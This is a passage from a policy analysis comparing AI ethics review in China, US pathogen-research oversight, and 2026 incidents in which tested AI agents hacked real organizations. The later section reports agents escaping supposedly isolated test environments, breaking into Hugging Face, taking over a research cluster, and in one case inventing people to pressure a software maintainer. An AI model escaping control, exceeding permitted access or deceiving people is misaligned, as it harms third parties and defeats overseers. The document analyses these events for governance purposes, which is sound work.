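| Second review | The three AI activities on the list | Outside panel | 30 more days |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | Committee, with outside specialists if necessary | 72 hours, or 36 hours before a second review |

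A service centre can review research in place of the committee. Applicants have three working days to appeal a decision, but the appeal goes to the body that made it.

The list of AI activities is the same in the draft and the final version, but the committee requirement changed. The draft required a committee at every organization "with the necessary prerequisites", while the final version returns to the 2023 test of whether an organization's research is sensitive. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation, overstates this duty by saying that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee. The final version also adds privacy to the review topics and names three more laws under which authorities can punish violations.

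Another change matters more for dangerous research. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final version mentions only its expected applications. A model that helps scientists design vaccines has a harmless expected use, though someone might misuse it to make a virus more dangerous. A committee can still ask about such misuse, because the measures cover risks to health in general, but the final version does not expressly require applicants to raise it.

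Both versions also let a developer skip the second review if other AI rules already require registration, filing or approval and include an ethics check. 工业和信息化部's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's explanation of the measures, presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption could free many public chatbots from second review, even though the item on public opinion seems to describe them. The ethics check might then come just before launch instead of before the research, since China's rules on generative AI apply mainly to services for the public.

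### Joint projects and people without an institution

Organizations that work together on an AI project may accept each other's review results, and the lead organization applies for any second review. The American draft on training runs left this point open. The organizations still have to agree on who leads, and they could choose the one with the most lenient committee. The 2023 measures also require a project with foreign partners to pass the ethics reviews that the partners' countries prescribe.

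An organization's status still affects which officials handle the second review. Companies owned by the central government, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to a national ministry. All other organizations apply to the province.

An organization without a suitable committee has to commission a review from someone else. Under the 2023 measures, it could use another organization's committee. For AI projects, the 2026 measures direct it to a service centre. Provincial or national authorities set up these centres within existing organizations and supervise them. The draft would have allowed a centre to carry out both reviews of the same project, but the final version bars this.

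People who belong to no institution also have to use a service centre. The 2023 measures had already allowed them to commission reviews, and *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024) lists this change among the measures' new features.

Neither set of measures specifies which organization should apply for ethics review when one pays another to do the research. Under the AI measures, the project leader must apply to their own organization's committee, so the contractor's committee would probably review the work and the client's might never see it.

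Small companies and individuals depend on service centres that may not exist yet. In May 2026, the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Its tasks include setting up committees and exploring how to build service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). In a province without a centre, an applicant could argue for using another organization's committee under the 2023 text, which applies to anything the AI measures don't cover.

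### Evidence from practice

Reporting rules should give the government good data on the reviews. Organizations must register a new committee within 30 days, register each listed project within 30 days of its approval, and report on both every year. The user manual for the national register, 中国科学技术信息研究所's *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), dates from November of that year. But the government doesn't seem to have published how many committees exist, how many AI projects they have reviewed or how many they have refused.

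The best evidence on practice comes from a survey of 313 Chinese organizations involved in innovation, reported in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026). It found some progress, but also incomplete rules, ineffective reviews and no system of regular training. The need to improve was most urgent at companies, which is a concern for AI because they train most of the largest models. The survey covered science and technology in general and came out before the AI measures, so it can't show whether AI developers comply with them. Two of the three researchers work at an institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, which helped issue the 2023 measures, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

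Local rules differ on which activities need review, so a project could need approval in one place and not in another. Chongqing's guideline, 重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), adds the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities that need review. At 中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院 (2026), a university research institute in Suzhou, even teaching projects need advance review if they raise AI ethics questions.

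It remains unclear whether an ethics review has ever stopped an AI project or substantially changed one, and published commentary does not settle the question. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), a state media report, quotes a Chinese expert who praises the 2026 measures as an improvement to the existing system. Geopolitechs, writing for foreign readers, compares the continuing checks to the regulation of drugs and medical research but offers no evidence of how committees behave.

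### The four test actors under the Chinese measures

Suppose that all four test actors work in mainland China.

Company A almost certainly needs its own committee. A general-purpose model probably raises enough ethical questions to need review, and the company's revenue, its spending and the 3×10^26 operations make no difference. If officials think the model can influence public opinion, the company needs a second review from the province, unless other AI rules already include an ethics check. The measures don't define the size of a project, so the company could submit a whole training programme once or each experiment separately. The measures apply even if the company never releases the model.

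Consortium B would normally go to the university's committee, and the corporate sponsor could accept the result. As the lead organization, the university would apply for any second review. It would apply to a national ministry if it belongs to a central body, and otherwise to the province. The number of operations the run takes doesn't matter, so the consortium gains nothing by leaving out failed runs. The 2023 measures require an applicant to explain how it will announce its results. Before training starts, while the consortium can still change its plans, the committee could therefore object to publishing the weights.

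Evaluator C would have a duty of its own, which it generally doesn't under the American and European rules. Testing how well a model can attack computers may threaten public order, so Evaluator C should apply for a review even though it trains nothing. A firm of 40 people may prefer using a service centre to setting up a committee of seven. The emergency procedure is only for public emergencies, so a client in a hurry might have to wait 30 days. A committee could perhaps approve a series of tests together and handle small changes through the simplified procedure. Testing isn't on the list for second review, which covers only development.

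Researcher D's 10^22 operations don't matter either. Fine-tuning a model on virology data may pose risks to health, so it probably needs a committee's approval, though not a second review. The committee would learn where the data come from, but the measures don't expressly require Researcher D to discuss misuse. The measures are written for project leaders with one employer. If both the university and the start-up have committees, a half-time professor could apply to whichever seems more likely to approve.

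## Review of dangerous pathogen research in the United States

American rules on dangerous pathogen research describe the hazardous work in detail, but most of them apply only to institutions that take federal money. In China, by contrast, an ethics committee has to review risky research no matter who pays for it. The US government has used its approach since 2012, much longer than any government has tried to regulate frontier AI.

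*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the policies to papers from 2012 in which researchers made H5N1 bird flu, a deadly but poorly transmissible virus, spread more easily among ferrets. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, though the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that the term also covers a lot of research that isn't high-risk.

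### Lists of agents and experiments

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced three earlier policies. Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results could also help someone do harm.

A project falls into the policy's Category 1 if it meets three conditions. It must involve a listed pathogen or toxin. Experts must expect it to produce at least one of nine listed outcomes, such as making the pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The institution or the funding agency must also judge that someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm with little or no further work. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* turns the first two conditions into a simple check. A researcher whose project matches an item on each list must flag it in the funding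 proposal.

Category 2 covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It lists only four outcomes, which include helping a pathogen evade human immunity and recreating an extinct pathogen such as the 1918 flu virus.

The lead researcher first assesses whether a project is covered, and a committee of at least five people at the institution checks that assessment. If the project is covered, the institution has 90 days to send the funding agency a plan for reducing the risks. The agency then aims to finish its review within another 90 days. A separate panel at the agency's parent department also examines Category 2 projects. The experiments can't start until the agency approves the plan. If a project turns out to be covered after it has begun, the researcher must stop and report it.

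### A duty that comes with federal money

These definitions apply regardless of who does the work, but the duties fall only on institutions that receive federal funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the project and for its other life-sciences research. The 2024 policy "strongly encouraged" everyone else to follow similar procedures.

The trigger therefore combines an activity test with an actor test, but the actor test does not depend on size or legal form. The policy defines a research institution to include companies and sole proprietorships, so a biotech start-up with a federal grant has the same duties as a university, while a wealthy private laboratory with no federal money has none. In practice this almost reverses New York's exemption for universities, since most universities with large biology departments take federal grants.

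Joint projects are easier to handle under this policy than under most of the AI rules. An institution that receives the federal award and passes part of it to others must notify the agency and make sure its partners follow the policy.

Agencies were supposed to make federally funded institutions confirm that they also reviewed their privately funded work, but only where the agency had legal authority to do so.

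### The Select Agent rules

A different set of rules applies whether or not a laboratory takes federal money. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress passed a law regulating the possession of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government's list of these "select agents" has several dozen entries, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Anyone who holds, uses or transfers a listed agent must register with the federal government, with limited exceptions, such as small amounts of some toxins.

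The institution has to register, name an official responsible for compliance and accept inspections. Each person with access to the agents also needs approval after an FBI background check. Possessing the agents without registering is a crime. Even a registered laboratory needs separate permission for some experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

The duty to register attaches to an activity, and possessing regulated material is enough to trigger it. Vetting the institution and the person separately works well for people with two jobs. If a scientist handles anthrax at a university and at a company, both places must be registered, and neither registration covers work at the other.

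Because the rules depend on a list, a private laboratory can work on an unlisted virus without registering, even if it is trying to make the virus more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping policies, some limited to select agents and others to federally funded research.

### Two laboratories outside federal review

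In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a private company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. The laboratory held nearly a thousand mice and thousands of vials, some labelled as containing HIV, malaria or tuberculosis. A US House committee reported in 2023 that federal health officials had declined to test the samples and, going by the labels, had found no select agents.

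The company apparently had no federal research funding, so the government had no reason under either system to know about the laboratory. There is no good evidence that the company was making pathogens more dangerous, so the case mainly shows how little officials can know about private laboratories.

A dispute at Boston University in 2022 was closer to the research the policies are meant to cover. Scientists there combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked why it hadn't been told, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that federal grants had only helped develop the tools. The university also denied that this was gain-of-function research, because the original virus had killed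 all the mice. The dispute shows how a well-regulated university can disagree with its funder about whether a project needs federal review.

### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

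The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research done without federal funding. If they lacked the legal powers to carry out the strategy, they had to propose legislation by the same deadline.

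On 18 June 2025, NIH gave institutions until the end of that month to check all the projects it funded (Elliott, 2025). The notice quoted by the University of Maine suspended support even for unfunded collaborations, so the effects went slightly beyond projects with their own grants.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and was released eight days later, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven dangerous outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes resemble those in the 2024 policy, but the new policy has no list of pathogens. A single federal panel must review projects that could have such an outcome before an agency can fund them.

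| Rule | What triggers it | Who must comply | Private laboratory with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy | Listed agent and outcome, or work on a potential pandemic pathogen | Federally funded institutions | Voluntary |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent and one of seven outcomes | Federally funded institutions and researchers, including applicants | Voluntary |
| Select Agent rules | Holding, using or transferring a listed agent | Almost anyone | Compulsory |

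Federally funded institutions have to check all their life-sciences research and report each year on any privately funded work that is dangerous or potentially dangerous, though the policy doesn't ban that work. Institutions without federal money are again only "strongly encouraged" to have equivalent procedures, but lacking them may count against an institution if it later applies for a grant or contract.

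The order therefore leaves the rules for private research largely unchanged. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports in a newsletter of 17 November that an interagency group is to explore further rules, including legislation. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until NIH sets its own detailed requirements.

### Why funding is the usual trigger

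A funder can set conditions because nobody has to accept its money. NIH already sets them through its safety rules for genetic engineering. A draft replacement would also cover naturally occurring pathogens but, according to NIH (2026), would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

A general ban would need a law. The first footnote of the July 2026 policy says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research at all American institutions. Congress would take much longer to pass a law than an agency would to change its grant terms, and opponents would have many chances to block the bill.

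Funding conditions have legal limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. Laboratory safety conditions are easier to defend because they mainly concern conduct. A free-speech objection would be much stronger if NIH required a university to get approval before publishing privately funded research.

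### Free speech and restrictions on AI research

Publishing research is speech, so the First Amendment also limits what a statute can do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this might affect AI. Scher works at MIRI, the non-profit whose draft treaty would ban some AI research.

Mark and Scher are most concerned about prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. They think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If officials could classify AI findings as secret, courts would presume the scheme unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

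They are more optimistic about a system for approving models. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that even if it did protect models, courts would probably accept an approval system with fair procedures. They see administrative law as the bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to authorize the system and ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

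Part of Mark and Scher's argument relies on a 1990s case brought by Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program abroad. A federal district court held that his code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, but only on source code, which people can read, and the court later withdrew the opinion. Mark and Scher contrast source code with code that only instructs a machine. That distinction supports treating weights differently, but the case left no binding precedent on either kind of code.

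The prior-restraint argument barely affects reporting duties, because a developer that has to tell the government about a training run can still start the run and publish the results. The developer could instead object that the law forces it to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A duty to file a confidential notice about chips and operations is much easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about a controversial subject.

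How a licensing rule fares under free-speech law depends largely on what needs the licence. Running thousands of chips for several months looks more like conduct than speech, while a licence to publish code or weights is closer to the one Bernstein challenged. When American courts let officials review speech in advance, they generally require short deadlines and quick access to a judge. An AI law that let an agency delay a decision indefinitely would be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if it covered publication.

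The argument applies fully to limits on publication. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret, as a reasonable precedent, but courts have hardly tested it. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A federal advisory board only asked journals to leave details out of the bird flu papers, and later changed its mind.

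The 2024 pathogen policy addressed publication through conditions on funding. The risk plan that the funding agency approved had to cover how researchers would communicate their results. A researcher who objected could turn down the grant. A private AI company ordered to follow a similar plan would have no such choice, and could challenge the order as a prior restraint.

### Computational work and biological AI models

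The 2024 policy includes a short section on computational research, including work with AI. It encourages institutions to review projects, regardless of who funds them, that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a pandemic pathogen or a new toxin. The section is explicitly voluntary, even for federally funded universities.

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". This means research in a country on a government list, or research abroad by a listed institution or person. Whether computational work is prohibited therefore depends on who takes part and where, not on how dangerous the model is.

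The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences only tells its science office to convene a group to "monitor advancements", and gives the group no power to approve or refuse projects. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates the group's role by describing it as a new oversight body that will review the use of AI in biology.

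Once a funded researcher proposes to make an agent designed by a model, the policy applies as it would to any other experiment. Review at that point makes sense if the same laboratory designs and makes the agent. It is much less useful if the researcher publishes the model, because an unfunded laboratory could then make the agent.

Companies that make synthetic DNA are another possible checkpoint. Federal standards call for them to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* page reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy from compliant suppliers by 13 July 2027. Here too, the binding rule applies to people with federal money. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that a Senate bill would require all such companies to screen their orders and customers. The bill would also cover privately funded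 customers, much as Biden's 2023 order tried to reach foreign AI developers through cloud providers.

A legal duty to screen would still need workable standards. From 13 October 2026, the federal standard covers what a sequence does as well as whether it resembles a known danger. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

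### Borderline experiments

Even with lists, institutions have to predict what an experiment will do. Under the 2024 policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be certain of it, but an outcome that is technically possible yet highly unlikely doesn't count.

Texas Tech University tells its researchers that testing an antiviral drug normally falls outside Category 2, but falls within it if the work is reasonably expected to create a resistant strain with enhanced pandemic potential. It also excludes basic studies of a virus, as long as they avoid riskier kinds of serial passage. In serial passage, researchers repeatedly move a virus from one animal or cell culture to the next, and the virus can adapt with each step. Two projects with the same virus and aim may therefore be classified differently because of one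 method.

The 2026 policy makes these judgements harder. It bans funding if there is a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, but may allow it after review if the outcome is only a potential one. The policy gives no figure for either level of risk. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* calls the distinction critical and advises institutions to develop procedures they can defend.

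An institution that fails to recognize and report dangerous work could lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. False statements could also lead to a fraud claim. Cautious institutions therefore have a reason to send harmless projects for review. To catch dangerous projects that were not reported, the federal panel may audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers say are not potentially dangerous. Neither New York's exemption nor China's ethics measures include an audit like this.

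### Burden and effect

Little public evidence exists on how much these reviews cost or how many accidents they prevent. Under the strictest earlier framework, which began in 2017, the US health department reviewed only a handful of projects in the first five years. Very few researchers may have wanted to do such dangerous work, the definition of which projects needed review may have been too narrow, or institutions may have failed to recognize projects that should have been reviewed.

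The 2026 policy creates more work for institutions because they have to screen all their life-sciences research, train researchers every year and appoint an official to certify funding applications. A small biotech company with one federal grant has to set up much of the same system as a large university.

Scientists disagree about whether the restrictions are worthwhile. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease and biosafety experts worry the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Studying how a virus might evade a vaccine, for example, can help researchers design a better one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against risky virus research, welcomes the policy, including its treatment of borderline projects, because no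 list could cover everything researchers might try.

A list gives researchers more certainty but misses new dangers. A broad definition can cover those dangers, but it leaves more projects waiting for a committee to decide what the definition means. The clearest harm so far has come from the pause since 2025, which has delayed research that reviewers might eventually have approved.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

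Like China's ethics measures, the pathogen rules describe dangerous research without using size or cost as a proxy. A similar list for AI could include Evaluator C's tests and Researcher D's fine-tuning. Institutions would still have to make difficult judgements about borderline projects, and AI researchers agree much less than biologists do about which experiments belong on such a list.

Another option, modeled on the Select Agent rules, is to register anyone who holds the weights of a particularly dangerous model and vet the staff who can access them. That might work for a few closely guarded models, but not for open weights. It is also very hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy of a file, whereas a laboratory can destroy its stock of a virus in front of witnesses.

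The comparison with AI fails most clearly on funding. NIH alone spends more than $40 billion a year, and few American universities could run a large biology programme without federal grants. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so Company A could decline a federal grant if it disliked the conditions. A rule based on federal research funding would therefore cover university laboratories with modest models and miss most frontier AI development.

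The government could also attach conditions to contracts to buy AI services or to agreements to use public supercomputers. These conditions would cover more companies than those on research grants do, but a company could still avoid them by giving up the contract or using its own chips. The government would need a law to cover every frontier developer.

### Consortium B and Researcher D

Consortium B has no binding duties under either pathogen policy because it trains a general-purpose model and doesn't handle biological agents. This is true even though the university probably receives federal money for life sciences. The 2024 policy would have encouraged a review only if the model could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

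A similar funding condition for AI would probably cover Consortium B if free time on a federal supercomputer counted as funding. The government could require a risk review before granting the time and make the university responsible for its partners. The condition could also cover the decision to publish the weights, which would be much harder to control by law. If the consortium moved the project to a cluster paid for by its corporate sponsor, the condition might no longer apply.

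Researcher D fine-tunes a model on virology data. If the model could directly help design a dangerous agent, the voluntary section of the 2024 policy covers this work. The university could review the project but wouldn't have to. The 2026 policy does not prohibit the fine-tuning unless it involves an entity of concern.

Suppose Researcher D then wants to make a virus that the model designed. If the work takes place at the university, and the university receives federal life-sciences funding, the work has to be reviewed. A dangerous project couldn't receive federal money, and the university would have to report it if someone else paid. If the start-up does the work with its own money and has no federal grants, review is voluntary unless the virus is a select agent. If it is a select agent, the start-up would have to register and Researcher D would need personal approval.

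If Researcher D is a key member of a federally funded project, the 2026 policy requires them to disclose outside support for their professional research, including equipment and other help from the start-up. The funding agency might therefore learn about the start-up job. But the policy is unclear about whether a professor with a federal grant also has to assess work done entirely at an unfunded company.

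## Capability evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

American pathogen policy describes the hazardous experiments it covers. American laws and bills on frontier AI use training compute, revenue and spending as triggers, so they don't describe tests of how well a model can attack computers. Between April and July 2026, AI models broke into real organizations, or tried to, during such tests. OpenAI ran one set itself, a contractor ran others for four large developers, and a British government institute ran another.

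Developers normally release a model with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. To measure what the underlying model can do, a tester switches the filters off or makes the model less likely to refuse, then gives it a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the simulation or doesn't act on what it can reach.

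### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

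According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (models working on their own over many steps) obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it never intended to release. A duty that began at release would therefore not have covered that model.

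In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how serious this was. The test may have encouraged risky behaviour, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

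OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside an analysis by two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the outside analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the signs in May and the agents' final week inside OpenAI's network. A government investigator could have set a wider scope.

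### One contractor and four developers

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems belonging to three organizations. All six involved test environments built by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for large developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had internet access, although their instructions said they did not.

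In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. In the third, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

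Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this in a statement on 4 August. Meta confirmed a similar breach by its Muse Spark model the next day. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta, which blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". A Meta spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective once the company had all the facts.

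Google's case took longer to become public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular had informed every affected developer in late July. Google said it had notified the authorities but didn't need to tell the public, because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time.

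The companies' accounts don't fully agree. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures made after Anthropic's to a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain, but Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. The developers describe the internet connection as a mistake. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The difference matters for liability because a contractor is mainly responsible for its own mistake, but the developer shares responsibility for an unclear agreement.

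Outsiders can't settle the question from Irregular's post. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who complained that the post gave no dates and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

### The British government's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its test agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

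In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm and published its account on 4 August.

In AISI's tests, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic's review found a breach in only one in every 23,500 runs. The gap is weak evidence about the models, because AISI deliberately opened the internet, counted failed attempts as well as breaches, and in some runs accidentally made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. A tester's choices can evidently affect results a great deal, and existing law on frontier models hardly regulates those choices.

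| Tests | Who ran them | When | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Large developer | July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's models | Large developer with a contractor | From April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Contractor | Date not published | OpenAI, 4 August |
| British tests | Government body | 25 to 28 July | AISI, 4 August |
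| Meta's model at Irregular | Contractor | Date not published | Meta, 5 August |
| Google's model at Irregular | Contractor | May | Wall Street Journal, September |

Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident of its own, as ETV Bharat also reports.

### Describing the activity in a law

All these testers measured a model's ability to attack computers, with its safeguards reduced and live systems within reach. A law could use the first two facts as a trigger, but access to live systems would be a poor one because testers may not know they have it. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their test environments were closed, so they would have concluded that a duty limited to tests with internet access didn't apply to them, and nobody would have had to check. It makes more sense to cover every test of this ability with reduced safeguards and require the tester to confirm that the environment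 is closed.

This trigger does fairly well on the three questions Bommasani and colleagues ask about thresholds. Testers know before they start that they will run a cyber test without the usual safeguards. The trigger is easy to measure when the model runs on its developer's own servers, because someone has to turn the safeguards off. Outsiders can't see the test, but the developer knows who has this access, so a regulator could compare the developer's records with the tester's.

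Open-weight models are harder to cover. Anyone can run one without the developer's filters, so a student who tries a hacking puzzle on a small open model would meet the same description. To exempt such work, a law would need to set a minimum level of capability, perhaps a score on an agreed test.

The duty would also have to apply to a testing programme rather than to each run. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish. A 30-day review like China's would make that schedule impossible unless a committee could approve a whole series of runs in advance.

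### Whether California required a report

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so California's law applied throughout these events. It defines a reportable "critical safety incident" in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
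- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in any of the incidents, so the parts on weights and loss of control do not apply. The known damage is also far below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk.

Only the part of SB 53 on deception might apply, and only to OpenAI. Its agents got around the company's controls and communicated through unauthorized channels. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that bypassing a control isn't the same as deceiving the people who built it. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it harder for the company to dispute the risk.

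If the incident was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it. The deadline was 4 August if the count starts on 20 July, or in June if it starts at the first sign of trouble in late May. California keeps these reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The other cases almost certainly fall outside the definition. Anthropic's models mostly believed they were still in an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign they had tried to escape. In the British tests, an agent deceived software volunteers, not the model's developer. Even if one of these cases had qualified, the developer would have had to report it. Neither Irregular nor AISI is known to have trained a frontier model, so SB 53 places no duty on them.

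### The same events under the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill's definition looks similar, but it drops the condition of death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists "loss of control" of a frontier model without defining it, and also covers any unauthorized access to a model's weights.

OpenAI's incident would very probably count as a loss of control. The agents left an environment that OpenAI had tried to close, and continued for days before its staff understood what was happening. If the agents had reached a frontier model's weights in OpenAI's network, that alone would have counted as a loss of control.

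The Irregular cases are less certain. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude attacked the wrong target while following its instructions. A developer could therefore argue that it never lost control. That seems to stretch the meaning of "control", since Anthropic didn't know for months that its models were attacking real companies. Google could make the argument more convincingly because its model stopped by itself, though only after it had entered three companies' systems.

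The British case probably qualifies too. AISI emphasizes that no agent escaped from its test environment, but for up to three days nobody was directing or watching what the agents did to outsiders.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the FRONTIER bill? | Who would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Arguable | Very probably | OpenAI |
| Models tested by Irregular | Almost certainly not | Arguable | Each developer |
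| British tests | Almost certainly not | Probably | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Congress could remove most of this doubt by adding unauthorized access to someone else's computer system to the definition. The definition would then cover such access regardless of what the model believed or whether anyone still controlled it.

The bill's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This can delay reports when someone else runs the test. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 6 August, nine days after the discovery. AISI or Irregular could have used the bill's channel for reports from the public, but the bill wouldn't have required them to. Officials must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public.

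The bill would have done more to reveal the pattern across developers. Irregular warned all of them in late July. If each had reported within three days, federal officials would have known by early August that one contractor's tests had affected four companies. The public learned this in mid-September.

A government tester raises another difficulty, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the lawful activity of the US federal government but not of other governments. In any case, Congress would struggle to impose duties on a British agency, because American courts generally can't hear cases against foreign governments. The developers are better placed to set terms, since AISI needs their permission to switch off the classifiers.

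### Who should have the duty

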